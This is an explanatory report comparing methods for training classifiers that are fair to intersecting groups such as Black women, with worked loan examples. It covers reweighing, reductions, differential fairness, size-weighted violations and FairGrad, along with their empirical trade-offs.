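# Training classifiers to be fair across intersecting groups: reweighting, reductions, regularisation and auditing games compared

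## How can a model treat women and Black people fairly and still be unfair to Black women?

Intersectional fairness means that automated decisions about people are as fair to groups defined by more than one social category as they are to the larger groups those categories describe. For example, a system that approves loans or screens job applicants should treat Black women as fairly as it treats women or Black people as a whole. Machine learning researchers began studying the problem in earnest around 2018, when several teams found that systems could seem acceptable when checked by race and by gender separately but still do badly for groups defined by both. Researchers have since proposed several training methods to prevent this.

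The idea comes from law. Crenshaw (1989), in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, criticised American courts for a "single-axis framework" that treated race and sex as separate questions. Her first example was a suit by five Black women against General Motors over a rule that laid off the newest workers first. According to the Eighth Circuit's appeal opinion, *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977), the company's St Louis plant employed one Black woman before 1970, a janitor, and the layoffs of January 1974 included every Black woman in production. The trial court rejected the sex claim because General Motors had hired women for years, though those women were white. It dismissed the race claim and recommended joining it to another lawsuit. The court held that the plaintiffs could allege race discrimination or sex discrimination, "but not a combination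 of both". The appeal judges did "not subscribe entirely" to this reasoning, but upheld part of the result on other grounds. Crenshaw notes that other courts disagreed with the trial court. So did the federal regulator, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), whose compliance manual has a section, *Race and Color Discrimination* (2006), with a heading for intersectional discrimination. According to a summary by the law firm Littler, federal employment law protects African American women even where white women and Black men suffer no discrimination.

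### Classifiers and fairness criteria

A classifier is a rule that predicts one of two outcomes for a person from their features, such as income and payment history. A training program fits the rule to past cases, each with a label that records the true outcome. For a loan, the label might be 1 if the person repaid and 0 if not, and the lender accepts applicants for whom the classifier predicts 1. A protected attribute is a personal characteristic, such as race or gender, for which the law or the designer aims to prevent unequal treatment. Deleting the attribute from the features does not prevent unequal treatment, because other features often reveal the attribute. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a postcode that correlates with race.

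Three criteria of fairness recur in this literature. Write h for the prediction, Y for the label and A for the protected attribute.

- Demographic parity asks for the same acceptance rate in every group: P(h = 1 | A = a) is the same for every value a.
- Equal opportunity asks for the same acceptance rate among people whose true label is positive: P(h = 1 | A = a, Y = 1) is the same for every a. Those who would repay have the same chance of a loan whatever their group.
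- Equalised odds adds the matching condition for people whose true label is negative, so that both true-positive and false-positive rates agree across groups.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equal opportunity and equalised odds because they thought demographic parity seriously flawed. A lender can satisfy demographic parity by choosing carefully among applicants from one group and carelessly among those from another, as long as the percentages match. And where repayment rates differ between groups, demographic parity rules out even a perfect predictor. Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, come down on the other side. Differences in measured merit or risk, they argue, are often themselves products of poverty and racism, and a criterion that takes the label at face value writes those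 differences into the decision. Much of the disagreement is about how far to trust the label. It does not affect the problem of intersecting groups, which arises under all three criteria. (The names are not quite stable, either: some later work uses "equal opportunity" for equal false-positive rates.)

### A thousand loan applicants

Suppose that 1,000 people apply for a loan and that the lender follows a classifier with the results below. The numbers are invented.

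| Group | Applicants | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 400 | 180 | 45% |
| White women | 400 | 220 | 55% |
| Black men | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| Black women | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| All men | 500 | 250 | 50% |
| All women | 500 | 250 | 50% |
| All white applicants | 800 | 400 | 50% |
| All Black applicants | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 500 | 50% |

An auditor finds that the lender accepts 50% of men and 50% of women, and also 50% of white applicants and 50% of Black applicants. The classifier therefore has exact marginal fairness, meaning fairness across the groups of each protected attribute taken separately. Yet the lender accepts only 30% of Black women, compared with 70% of Black men and 55% of white women. The higher rate for white women offsets the low rate for Black women in the average for women, and the higher rate for Black men does the same in the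 average for Black applicants. This is close to what happened in the General Motors case, where the hiring of white women answered the charge of sex discrimination.

A lender that accepts half of each of the four groups passes both checks. It still passes if it moves one acceptance from a Black woman to a Black man and another from a white man to a white woman, because the totals for men, women, white and Black applicants stay the same. Twenty such swaps produce the table above. After fifty, the lender accepts every Black man and no Black woman, yet its acceptance rate is still 50% for each sex and each race. In this population, marginal fairness therefore sets no minimum acceptance rate for Black women. Each swap changes the rates of the two Black groups by a full percentage point but those of the two white groups by only a quarter of a point, because the white groups are four times as large.

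The table records decisions, not repayments, so it can directly test only demographic parity. But if all 1,000 applicants would repay, the same decisions would satisfy equal opportunity by race and by gender while violating it for Black women.

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) introduced the usual name for this problem. Fairness gerrymandering means being fair on each attribute taken separately while being unfair to combinations of them, by intent or by accident. In the paper's extreme example, a population is split evenly and independently by race and gender, and a classifier accepts exactly the Black men and the white women. It therefore accepts 50% of each single-attribute group, such as women or Black people, but no Black women.

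Invented tables show only that this kind of unfairness is possible. Kearns and colleagues report that standard learning methods unintentionally produced similar violations on real data. More recently, *Failing on Bias Mitigation* (2026) used government data and found that a small neural network performed fairly for people in the category "Africa" but was significantly unfair to those recorded as both African and Muslim. The best-known finding comes from Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), who tested commercial face-analysis systems. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that these systems got darker-skinned women wrong more often than lighter-skinned men, with a gap in error rates of up to 34 percentage points. *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning* (Gohar and Cheng, 2023) describes the disparity as larger at the intersection than on either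 attribute alone. This suggests that checking only gender or only skin colour would have revealed some of the disparity but understated its size, which is slightly different from the loan table, where checking one attribute at a time finds no unfairness.

For a long time, few people checked whether models were unfair to intersecting groups such as Black women. *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning* (Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky, 2022) reviewed 26 much-cited papers that proposed fairness algorithms. Only 16 of the algorithms could handle an attribute with more than two values, and only 7 of the papers reported results on more than one attribute.

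Comparing rates across groups captures only part of what Crenshaw meant by intersectionality. She wrote that Black women sometimes suffer discrimination similar to white women's or Black men's, sometimes the two combined, and sometimes discrimination "as Black women", which is not a sum of the other kinds. A gap in acceptance rates can reveal any of these harms but can't distinguish between them. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes its own measurements as capturing a narrower, quantitatively observable aspect of the concept.

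### Which groups, and how many

Ruling out gerrymandering requires choosing a group family, the set of groups over which the fairness constraint must hold. *Fairness with Overlapping Groups* (Yang, Cisse and Koyejo, 2020) sets out the main choices. Suppose there are M protected attributes with two values each.

Single-attribute groups, such as women, men, Black people and white people, fix one of M two-valued attributes and ignore the rest. There are 2M of these groups, and they overlap: a Black woman belongs to both "women" and "Black people". Intersectional groups fix all M attributes, so there are 2 to the power M of them and each person belongs to exactly one. Partial combinations fix any selection of the attributes and leave the others open, so "old women of any race" counts as a group alongside "women" and "old Black women". Each attribute can then take its first value, take its second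 value or be left open, which gives 3 to the power M groups.

| Group family | Number of groups | M = 2 | M = 3 | M = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-attribute groups | 2M | 4 | 6 | 20 |
| Full intersections | 2^M | 4 | 8 | 1,024 |
| Partial combinations | 3^M | 9 | 27 | 59,049 |

The nine rows of the loan table are the partial combinations for M = 2. With sex, age and race, the 27 partial combinations consist of 6 groups that fix one attribute, 12 that fix two, 8 that fix all three, and one that fixes none and so contains everybody.

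Real attributes often have more than two values, which makes the counts rise faster. In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) work through a European case with three two-valued attributes, one three-valued attribute, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities or localities. This gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 9 × 12 = 2,592 full intersections, not counting age. The same counting rule as before would give 14,040 partial combinations.

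Adding attributes increases the number of groups but not the amount of data. If 1,000 applicants are spread over the 1,024 intersections of ten binary attributes, the average group has less than one member. Himmelreich and colleagues point out that a classifier's accuracy on a group of one is either 0 or 1, which is no basis for judging whether it is fair. An American court had already met this problem in *Moore v Hughes Helicopters*, another of Crenshaw's cases. The court allowed a Black woman who alleged bias in promotions to use only statistics on Black women, and that sample was too small to prove anything.

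A designer has to limit which groups are protected, because no imperfect classifier can be fair to every conceivable group. As Kearns and colleagues observe, any classifier that makes mistakes is unfair to the set of people it gets wrong. Gohar and Cheng warn, though, that a limit chosen because it is convenient to compute may repeat the gerrymandering it was supposed to prevent. One advantage of using full intersections is that, under weak conditions, fairness across them implies marginal fairness, as Yang and colleagues prove. The loan table shows that the reverse does not hold. A designer must also decide whether a gap should count for less in a small group, as in the size-weighted violation of Kearns and colleagues, or equally whatever the group's size, as in the differential fairness of Foulds and colleagues.

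### Training with weights and costs

Ordinary training searches a family of classifiers, such as decision trees or neural networks, for the one with the lowest average error on the training examples. All mistakes count equally, and the objective doesn't refer to groups. Black women make up a tenth of the loan applicants. If one classifier misjudges ten more of them than another does, but eleven fewer white men, it has a lower average error and training will select it.

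One way to take groups into account in training is to count some mistakes more than others. In weighted training, each example i has a weight W_i of zero or more, and the program minimises the total weight of the examples the classifier gets wrong. Giving an example a weight of 3 has the same effect as including it three times.

Cost-sensitive classification looks more general. Each example carries two costs, C0 for predicting 0 and C1 for predicting 1, and the program minimises the sum of the costs of its predictions. The two problems are nevertheless equivalent. Whatever the classifier predicts for an example, the cost is at least the smaller of C0 and C1. If it makes the dearer prediction, the difference comes on top:

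cost = min(C0, C1) + |C0 − C1| × (1 if the prediction is the dearer one, 0 if not)

The first term is the same for every classifier, so it doesn't affect which one is best. The remaining term defines a weighted problem in which the weight is the difference between the two costs and the label is the prediction with the lower cost. To convert a weighted problem back into one with costs, we assign a cost of W_i to the wrong prediction and zero to the right one.

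Suppose the lender wants to accept more Black women, so it subtracts a bonus from the penalty for accepting each one. Before the bonus, the penalty is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct prediction.

| Applicant | Bonus | Cost of refusing (C0) | Cost of accepting (C1) | Training label | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 0 | 1 | 0 | accept | 1 |
| Would repay | 0.3 | 1 | −0.3 | accept | 1.3 |
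| Would default | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | refuse | 0.7 |
| Would default | 1.4 | 0 | −0.4 | accept | 0.4 |

A small bonus makes the good risks in the group count for more and the bad risks for less. A large one reverses the label of the bad risks, so the program trains on them as if they should get the loan. Weights alone cannot do this if the recorded labels stay the same. The equivalence is also useful in practice, because any learning program that accepts weighted examples can solve a cost-sensitive problem. The method of Agarwal and colleagues requires nothing more of the program, which can remain a black box with no definition of fairness inside it.

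Wang and colleagues compared five approaches to intersectional fairness, which differ in what they change. Reweighting changes the weights of the training examples once, before training. The reductions method of Agarwal and colleagues solves a series of weighted classification problems, adjusting the weights after each one according to which fairness constraints the classifier violated. Yang and colleagues build a mixture of classifiers and pick one at random for each applicant. Kearns and colleagues pair the learner with an auditor that searches the family of groups for the one with the worst fairness violation, and the learner then produces a new classifier in response. Foulds and colleagues change the loss, the quantity that training minimises, by adding a penalty that grows with the unfairness between intersectional groups.

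## How is unfairness to an intersecting group measured, and how much does the group's size count?

A designer has to decide how to measure unfairness before training a classifier to be fair. Four measures are common in work on intersecting groups. They can rank the same two classifiers in opposite orders, mainly because they give small groups different weight. In the formulas below, r is the overall acceptance rate, r(g) is the acceptance rate in group g, and P(g) is the group's share of the population.

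### Four measures

The simplest measure is the largest unweighted gap between any two groups:

largest gap = maximum of |r(g) − r(g′)| over all pairs of groups

*APFEx* (2025), which proposes a training method for intersectional fairness, applies this formula to acceptance rates and true-positive rates. In the loan table, Black men have the highest acceptance rate (70%) and Black women the lowest (30%), so the largest gap is 40 percentage points. Other researchers compare each group with the whole population, which gives a largest gap of 20 points here, or with everyone outside the group. The pairwise measure depends only on the two most extreme groups, and *Toward Unifying Group Fairness Evaluation from a Sparsity Perspective* (2025) found that it can take extreme values when there are many groups.

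Kearns and colleagues multiply each group's gap from the overall rate by the group's share of the population. The result is the size-weighted violation, and the designer sets a maximum for it, gamma:

P(g) × |r − r(g)| ≤ γ for every group g in the family

The violation is 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.02 for Black women and 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 for white men. All four intersections have the same violation, although the gap is 20 points for each Black group and only 5 for each white one. This is because the measure is the number of acceptances a group lacks, or has in excess, as a share of all applicants. If the lender accepted every group at the overall rate, it would accept 50 Black women and 200 white men. It actually accepts 30 and 180, which is 20 too few in each case, or 0.02 of the 1,000 applicants.

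Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026) prove in *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* that dividing the violation by the product of the overall acceptance and refusal rates gives the difference between the group's share of accepted people and its share of refused people. Black women make up 6% of the accepted applicants and 14% of the refused ones, a difference of 8 points. Dividing the violation of 0.02 by the product of the two rates, 0.5 × 0.5, gives the same figure, 0.08.

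Differential fairness, the measure of Foulds and colleagues, uses ratios instead of gaps and ignores group size. A classifier has differential fairness at level epsilon if

e^−ε ≤ P(h = y | g) / P(h = y | g′) ≤ e^ε

for every pair of intersectional groups and for both outcomes y, acceptance and refusal. The smallest epsilon that works is the logarithm of the largest ratio. In the loan table that is ln(0.70/0.30), about 0.85. Foulds and colleagues modelled the definition on the 80% rule, an American guideline that treats a hiring or similar process as suspect if one group's success rate is below four fifths of another's. The rule corresponds to an epsilon of −ln 0.8, or about 0.22, but covers only the favourable outcome. This matters when most people succeed. A lender that accepts 98% of one group and 90% of another easily satisfies the rule, but it refuses the second group five times as often,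 so its epsilon is 1.61.

If a classifier satisfies differential fairness across full intersections, it also satisfies it for each single attribute, with no increase in epsilon. The size-weighted violation, however, can be larger for a single attribute than for the intersections. On COMPAS, a dataset about American criminal defendants, Foulds and colleagues measured a violation of 0.066 for gender alone and 0.060 for the intersections of race and gender. This can happen because shortfalls in the smaller groups add up. For example, a lender that accepts 20 too few Black women and 20 too few white women accepts 40 too few women. A designer who uses the size-weighted measure therefore has to include "women" explicitly in the family of groups.

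The fourth measure is the error rate of the worst-off group:

worst-group error = maximum of P(h ≠ Y | g) over all groups

Gohar and Cheng trace this approach to the philosopher John Rawls, whose principle of justice allows inequalities but aims to make the worst-off as well off as possible. The measure needs labels, which the loan table lacks, so suppose that all 1,000 applicants would repay. Every refusal is then an error, and the worst-group error is 70%, the share of Black women whom the lender wrongly refuses. If the lender refuses 40 more Black men, so that their acceptance rate also falls to 30%, the gap between the two Black groups disappears but the worst-group error is still 70%. Closing a gap this way is called levelling down, and a designer who minimises worst-group error gains nothing by it. However, a classifier with error rates of 1% and 5% in two groups has a low worst-group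 error despite the fivefold difference.

Kearns and colleagues also define a version of their measure for false-positive rates. They call equality of those rates "equal opportunity", both there and in a follow-up, *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (2018). In this report, the term means equal true-positive rates.

In the false-positive version, the weight is the share of the whole population that belongs to the group and has a negative label. If ten of the 1,000 applicants are Black women who would default, the weight for Black women is 0.01 instead of 0.1, and the same gamma permits a gap ten times as large.

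### Should a small group count for less?

Suppose a lender accepts 50% of all applicants but only 10% of a group that makes up 1% of them. The group's size-weighted violation is 0.01 × 0.40 = 0.004, so the lender passes a limit of 0.005. But the overall acceptance rate is five times the group's rate, so epsilon is at least 1.61. If the lender refused everyone in the group, the violation would rise only to 0.005, which still passes, while epsilon would be infinite. Himmelreich and colleagues state that, in general, a group c times smaller may have a gap c times larger, and a group whose share is below the limit has no protection.

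Kearns and colleagues built this in deliberately. They argue that a measure has to tolerate some unfairness to small groups because nobody can estimate those groups' rates reliably. In return they get a strong guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, the violation in a sample of m people differs from the true violation, for every classifier and every group at once, by no more than roughly

√( ((d_H + d_G) log m + log(1/δ)) / m )

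Here d_H and d_G are the VC dimensions of the classifiers and of the groups. VC dimension is a standard measure of how varied a family of rules is. The variable m is the number of people in the whole dataset, not just in one group.

Weighting by group size reduces the effect of chance in small groups. Suppose the lender decided each application by tossing a fair coin. The acceptance rate would typically differ from 50% by about 2.5 percentage points in a group of 400 and by about 16 points in a group of 10. If those groups come from a sample of 1,000, multiplying each difference by the group's share of the sample gives 0.010 for the large group and 0.0016 for the small one, which leaves very little noise from the small group.

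Much of the evidence of unfairness is also lost as a group shrinks. But chance variation grows only with the inverse square root of the group's size, whereas the weight falls in direct proportion to size. The table below compares two groups of loan applicants with the 1% group, taken as 10 people out of 1,000.

| Group | People | Gap from 50% | Typical chance variation | Gap ÷ chance variation | Size-weighted violation |
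|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 400 | 5 points | 2.5 points | 2 | 0.02 |
| Black women | 100 | 20 points | 5 points | 4 | 0.02 |
| The 1% group | 10 | 40 points | 16 points | 2.5 | 0.004 |

The evidence of unequal treatment is twice as strong for Black women as for white men, but the two groups' violations are equal. For the 1% group, the evidence is slightly stronger than for white men, yet the violation is a fifth as large. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) reports the same mismatch in real data. On COMPAS and on Adult, a dataset of incomes from the American census, no single limit on a size-weighted gap separated the statistically significant violations from the rest. The difficulty of estimating unfairness for small groups therefore justifies caution, but not a discount this steep.

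Weighting unfairness by group size also has an ethical defence. If each wrongly refused loan matters equally, 20 missing acceptances are equally bad in a large group and a small one. Islam, Keya and colleagues (2023) recognise this utilitarian defence in *Differential Fairness*, a longer version of the work by Foulds and colleagues, but answer that maximising total welfare can leave many people badly off.

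Foulds and colleagues object mainly that weighting by group size discounts the minorities whom intersectionality is about. In their example, a classifier gives the favourable outcome to 80% of a majority and 10% of a minority. If the minority is half the population, the size-weighted violation is 0.175. If it is 1%, the violation is about 0.007, although the classifier treats its members the same way. Epsilon is 2.08 in both cases. On the Adult data, they found that size-weighted violations tended to rise with group size, so a small group will rarely determine whether a classifier passes.

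Himmelreich and colleagues also worry about the incentive this creates, since leaving a group out of the data is an easy way to look fair. If the lender in the earlier example collects enough extra data on the 1% group to make it 2% of the dataset, the group's violation doubles to about 0.008 and the same classifier now fails. The definition of Kearns and colleagues refers to the population, not the sample, so a designer can partly avoid this problem by taking each group's share from a census, although that doesn't help a group that really is rare.

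Defenders of weighting by group size can reply that Kearns and colleagues had a different aim, which was to rule out gerrymandering against any of a vast number of groups, many with hardly any members in the data. Němeček and colleagues chose size-weighted measures for their own training method partly because these account for sparse data. They concede that neglecting small groups is a shortcoming, but see value in checking every group that can be checked. Foulds and colleagues call the size-weighted measure a valid notion of fairness, though one that falls short of what intersectional feminists have asked for.

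Differential fairness has the opposite weakness, because it needs enough data from every group. Its guarantee resembles that of Kearns and colleagues, except that m counts only the members of one intersectional group. Foulds and colleagues accept this requirement in exchange for removing the weight. They expect most applications to involve two or three attributes and between 4 and 32 groups, for which enough data is often available. This is too optimistic for some standard datasets. Ferrara and colleagues report that intersecting even two attributes can produce groups so small that an apparent violation can't be distinguished from chance. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) takes its title from the point at which the uncertainty exceeds the disparity being measured.

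To keep tiny groups from producing infinite ratios, Foulds and colleagues can add a small number α to the counts of acceptances and refusals:

estimated acceptance rate = (accepted + α) / (group size + 2α)

Suppose a group has two members and the lender refuses both. The group's estimated acceptance rate is 25% if α is 1, and 4.5% if α is 0.1. Epsilon is then 0.69 in the first case and 2.40 in the second, when the group is compared with a large group accepted at 50%. The difference comes entirely from the analyst's choice of α, since the data are the same. Němeček and colleagues object that with many protected attributes this choice determines the measure's value, which makes the measure uninformative.

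I would not expect more argument to settle the dispute, because so much depends on the group family.

### Why two methods can both win

Each training method enforces a particular measure of unfairness, which affects how well it appears to do in a comparison. Suppose one method produces the lender that accepts 10% of the 1% group and about 50% of everyone else, and another produces a lender that accepts 45% of one half of the population and 55% of the other. The first method is fairer by size-weighted violation (0.004 against 0.025), but the second is fairer by epsilon (0.20 against more than 1.6).

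Foulds and colleagues compared the two measures on COMPAS by training neural networks with a penalty on either epsilon or the size-weighted violation. They set the penalty to zero when the penalised measure was below a chosen target.

| What the penalty targets | Epsilon | Size-weighted violation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.773 | 0.035 | 70.0% |
| Size-weighted violation of 0 | 0.404 | 0.007 | 69.0% |
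| Epsilon of 0.22 (the 80% rule) | 0.281 | 0.021 | 68.4% |
| Epsilon of 0 | 0.180 | 0.006 | 68.6% |

In the two middle rows, each network does better on the measure it was trained on. With a target of zero, however, the network trained on epsilon did better on both measures, though its accuracy was 0.4 percentage points lower than that of the network trained on the size-weighted violation. On Adult, training on epsilon gave better results on both measures with either target. These results compare only the two penalties and not the full methods, because Foulds and colleagues did not use the training algorithm of Kearns and colleagues.

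There is some mathematical reason to expect this pattern. A low epsilon guarantees a low size-weighted violation, because when all the ratios between groups are close to 1, the gaps are small, and multiplying them by the groups' shares makes them smaller still. The reverse is not true, because a small enough group can have any ratio without breaking the limit on the size-weighted violation.

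## What can changing the weights of training examples achieve?

Changing the weights of the training examples is perhaps the simplest way to make a classifier fairer, because the training program itself stays the same. Kamiran and Calders (2012), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, described a version that they called reweighing. Each example gets a weight that depends only on the person's group and label:

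weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label)

The numerator is the share of people who would have this group and label if the two were statistically independent, and the denominator is the share who actually do. Combinations that are rarer than expected get a weight above 1, and those that are more common than expected get a weight below 1. In the weighted data, every group has the same acceptance rate, while the groups' sizes and the overall acceptance rate are unchanged.

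Suppose the loan table records past decisions by the lender's staff, and the lender wants to use those decisions as training labels. Black applicants are 20% of the total, half of all applicants were successful, and successful Black applicants are 10% of the total, so their weight is 0.2 × 0.5 / 0.1 = 1. In fact every weight based on race alone is 1, and so is every weight based on gender alone. A lender that reweighs by one attribute at a time ends up with the data it started with. Weights based on the four intersections do change the data:

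| Group | Accepted | Weight of each | Refused | Weight of each | Weighted totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 180 | 1.11 | 220 | 0.91 | 200 and 200 |
| White women | 220 | 0.91 | 180 | 1.11 | 200 and 200 |
| Black men | 70 | 0.71 | 30 | 1.67 | 50 and 50 |
| Black women | 30 | 1.67 | 70 | 0.71 | 50 and 50 |

Kamiran and Calders considered only one attribute with two values, but a designer can treat combinations such as "Black woman" and "white man" as the values of a single attribute. The number of weights doubles with each added two-valued attribute, as *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) points out, so two attributes need 8 weights and ten need 2,048.

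Merging groups to reduce their number can bring the problem back. The version of reweighing in AIF360, IBM's toolkit of fairness algorithms, requires the user to sort people into privileged and unprivileged groups. Suppose the lender puts Black women in one group and everyone else in the other, and computes one pair of weights for each group. The weighted acceptance rate of Black women rises to 50%, and the average for everyone else falls from 52% to 50%. But Black men are still at 68%, and white men, who started below average, drop from 45% to 43%.

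### Why balanced data can still produce unequal decisions

Reweighing guarantees equal acceptance rates in the training data but not in the classifier's decisions. Kamiran and Calders claim only that a classifier trained on balanced data is "likely" to discriminate less.

The reason is easiest to see in a classifier that uses each applicant's race and gender to estimate p, the chance that someone with these features was accepted in the past. Without weights, it accepts people for whom p is above 50%. With weights, it accepts a Black woman if 1.67 × p exceeds 0.71 × (1 − p), which is true when p is above 30%. The weights therefore lower the threshold for Black women from 50% to 30%, but how many more are accepted depends on how many have a p between those values.

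Suppose that, of the 100 Black women, staff accepted 18 of the 32 with a long credit history and 12 of the 68 with a short one. The estimated chances are 56% and 18%, so the classifier accepts the 32 women with a long history and refuses the rest, as it would have done without weights. Black women have an acceptance rate of 50% in the weighted data, but the classifier accepts 32% of them.

A classifier that doesn't use race or gender can't apply a separate threshold to each group, but its other features may still reveal group membership. Kamiran and Calders trained decision trees on unweighted data, with and without sex as a feature. On American income data, the gap between men and women was 16.5 percentage points with sex included and 16.7 without it. On Dutch census data, removing sex cut the gap from 34.9 points to 17.9.

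Reweighting changes decisions only for people near the boundary between acceptance and refusal. Preferential sampling, another of Kamiran and Calders's methods, uses this directly by duplicating or removing the examples closest to that boundary until each combination of group and label reaches its expected size. On the income data, it reduced a decision tree's gap from 16.5 points to 3.3, while accuracy fell from 86.1% to 84.3%. Plain reweighing also kept accuracy high, but its trade-off between accuracy and discrimination was worse. All these tests used a single attribute with two values.

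The same weights that lower the approval threshold for Black women raise it for Black men, from 50% to 70%. This may be right if staff used to favour Black men unfairly. If the labels record actual repayment, however, the lender will turn away some Black men who would probably have repaid. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of harm in 3,000 simulated datasets with accurate labels, using medical cases instead of loans. Reweighing narrowed the gap between two groups' rates of missed cases, but partly by missing more cases in the group where the condition was more common. When that group was a minority, its miss rate rose by 6 percentage points, which accounted for about three quarters of the narrowing, so the gap shrank largely through levelling down. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so a designer who looked only at accuracy would not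 notice.

Al Noman, Hashem and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Demographic Balance*, found a more extreme case when predicting deaths in intensive care. A network trained with sample weights had high accuracy and almost no false alarms, but it detected a median of only about 15% to 45% of deaths, depending on the ethnic group. The unweighted network and the other methods detected roughly 70% to 96%.

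### Empty and nearly empty cells

Reweighing works only if the data contain at least one example of every combination of group and label. After fifty swaps in the loan table, the lender accepts no Black women at all. The formula then divides by zero for accepted Black women, and there is nobody to give the weight to. Each of the 100 refused Black women gets a weight of 0.1 × 0.5 / 0.1 = 0.5. Black women now count for half as much as before, and their acceptance rate in the weighted data is still zero.

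Changing labels can help where changing weights cannot. In a method that Kamiran and Calders call massaging, a scoring model ranks the refused members of the disadvantaged group, and the designer relabels the highest-ranked as accepted and an equal number of low-ranked accepted members of the favoured group as refused. This is more intrusive than reweighting, because the training data then contain decisions that nobody made.

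A cell with one member causes a different problem. Suppose a group has 10 members among 1,000 applicants and the lender accepted one of them. That person's weight is 0.01 × 0.5 / 0.001 = 5, as much as the other nine combined. Anything unusual about this applicant will strongly influence what the classifier learns about successful members of the group. If the lender had accepted one more, each of the two would have a weight of 2.5.

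Such cells are common in real data. Al Noman and colleagues divided patients by ethnicity, gender and insurance into 30 intersections. In their test set, the median intersection had about 45 patients and 5 deaths, and the fewest deaths in any intersection was 1. For this reason, Němeček and colleagues conclude that treating each intersection as a value of one new attribute is not enough.

### Giving small groups more weight

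Another common approach weights each example in inverse proportion to the size of its group. For the four groups in the loan table to count equally, each needs a total weight of 250, so every Black applicant gets a weight of 2.5 and every white applicant 0.625. Oversampling does the same thing by repeating examples from the smaller groups.

Giving a small group extra weight addresses under-representation but not unequal labels. It keeps training from neglecting Black women because they are few, but accepted and refused Black women get the same weight, so their acceptance rate in the weighted data is still 30%. If the past decisions were unfair, the classifier may learn the unfairness more accurately.

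Al Noman and colleagues tested a version of this idea by randomly cutting every intersection to the size of the smallest, regardless of who had died, and retraining the last layers of a network on the balanced sample. The false alarm rate fell, for example from about 31% to 23% among patients on Medicare, and the network still detected around 80% or more of deaths in each insurance group. However, error rates still differed between intersections. Among four large intersections of white patients, each with more than 500 people, the detection rate ranged from 68% to 78%. Across all 30 intersections, it ranged from 33% to 100%, but much of that spread comes from groups with very few deaths.

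Some methods generate new examples instead of repeating existing ones. Wang and colleagues object to doing this with faces, because changing a pictured person's race can resemble blackface. They leave open whether it would be acceptable if only a machine saw the images.

### Updating the weights during training

Fixed weights can't respond if the classifier is still unfair after training. Maheshwari and Perrot (2022), in *FairGrad*, proposed a method that measures the gaps at every training step and adjusts the weights accordingly. Suppose the training data contain 2,000 people, half of whom would repay, and that the current classifier accepts those 1,000 good risks at the rates in the loan table. To aim for equal opportunity, the program repeats five steps:

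1. It predicts the outcome for everyone in a batch, a small random sample of the training data.
2. Among people who would repay, it subtracts the overall acceptance rate from each group's rate. The result is −0.20 for Black women and +0.20 for Black men.
3. It multiplies each result by a small step size, such as 0.01, and adds it to the group's dual weight, the price that the program currently puts on violating that group's fairness constraint. Starting from zero, the dual weights become −0.002 and +0.002.
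4. It computes the new training weights. Black women who would repay are 5% of the training data, so their weight starts at 0.050. Subtracting the dual weight raises it to 0.052, while the weight for Black men falls to 0.048.
5. It multiplies each group's average loss by the group's weight, adds up the results and adjusts the model slightly to reduce the total.

The full formula in the fourth step has another term, which is zero here because the four dual weights cancel out. The last step uses a smooth loss instead of the error rate because a tiny change to a model usually leaves its number of errors unchanged, so the program can't use the error rate to choose how to adjust the model.

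If the gaps stayed the same, the weight for Black women would double after 25 rounds and the weight for Black men would reach zero. After that it would become negative, and training would reward the program for refusing Black men who would repay. Maheshwari and Perrot deliberately allow negative weights, because they prove that non-negative weights are sometimes not enough to equalise error rates. Non-negative weights can at most make training focus entirely on the worst-off group. If some unequal classifier gives even that group a lower error rate than the best equal classifier does, training with non-negative weights will favour the unequal one. Equality then requires rewarding mistakes on the better-off groups. Maheshwari and Perrot acknowledge the connection to levelling down and offer a version that tolerates gaps up to a chosen size.

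The method was tested on the Adult income data with four groups defined by race and gender. The results below are for equalised odds, averaged over five runs. Gaps are percentage-point differences from the overall rate.

| Model | Weights | Accuracy | Average gap | Gap for the worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | None | 84.4% | 5.6 | 15.9 |
| Linear | Inverse group size | 84.5% | 5.9 | 17.0 |
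| Linear | FairGrad | 81.6% | 2.0 | 4.9 |
| Small neural network | None | 83.5% | 5.2 | 17.7 |
| Small neural network | Inverse group size | 82.0% | 2.9 | 10.1 |
| Small neural network | FairGrad | 81.3% | 2.0 | 4.4 |

FairGrad reduced the worst-off group's gap by more than two thirds in both models. Weighting by inverse group size helped the network but not the linear model, which suggests that its effect is hard to predict. The loss of two or three points of accuracy is larger than it looks, because giving everyone the same answer already scores 75% on these data. Updating the weights does not guarantee an improvement. FairBatch, a similar method that draws more examples from disadvantaged groups into each batch, increased the network's average gap to 8.1 points.

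The reweighting method in Wang and colleagues' comparison also updates its weights during training. It lowers the weight of a group's positive examples when the group's true-positive rate is above the overall rate and raises it when the rate is lower. On census income data for California, this reduced the largest gap in true-positive rates among Black women, Black men, white women and white men from 13.9 percentage points to 2.8. But the group with the lowest share of high earners still had a lower true-positive rate, on average, than the group with the highest share.

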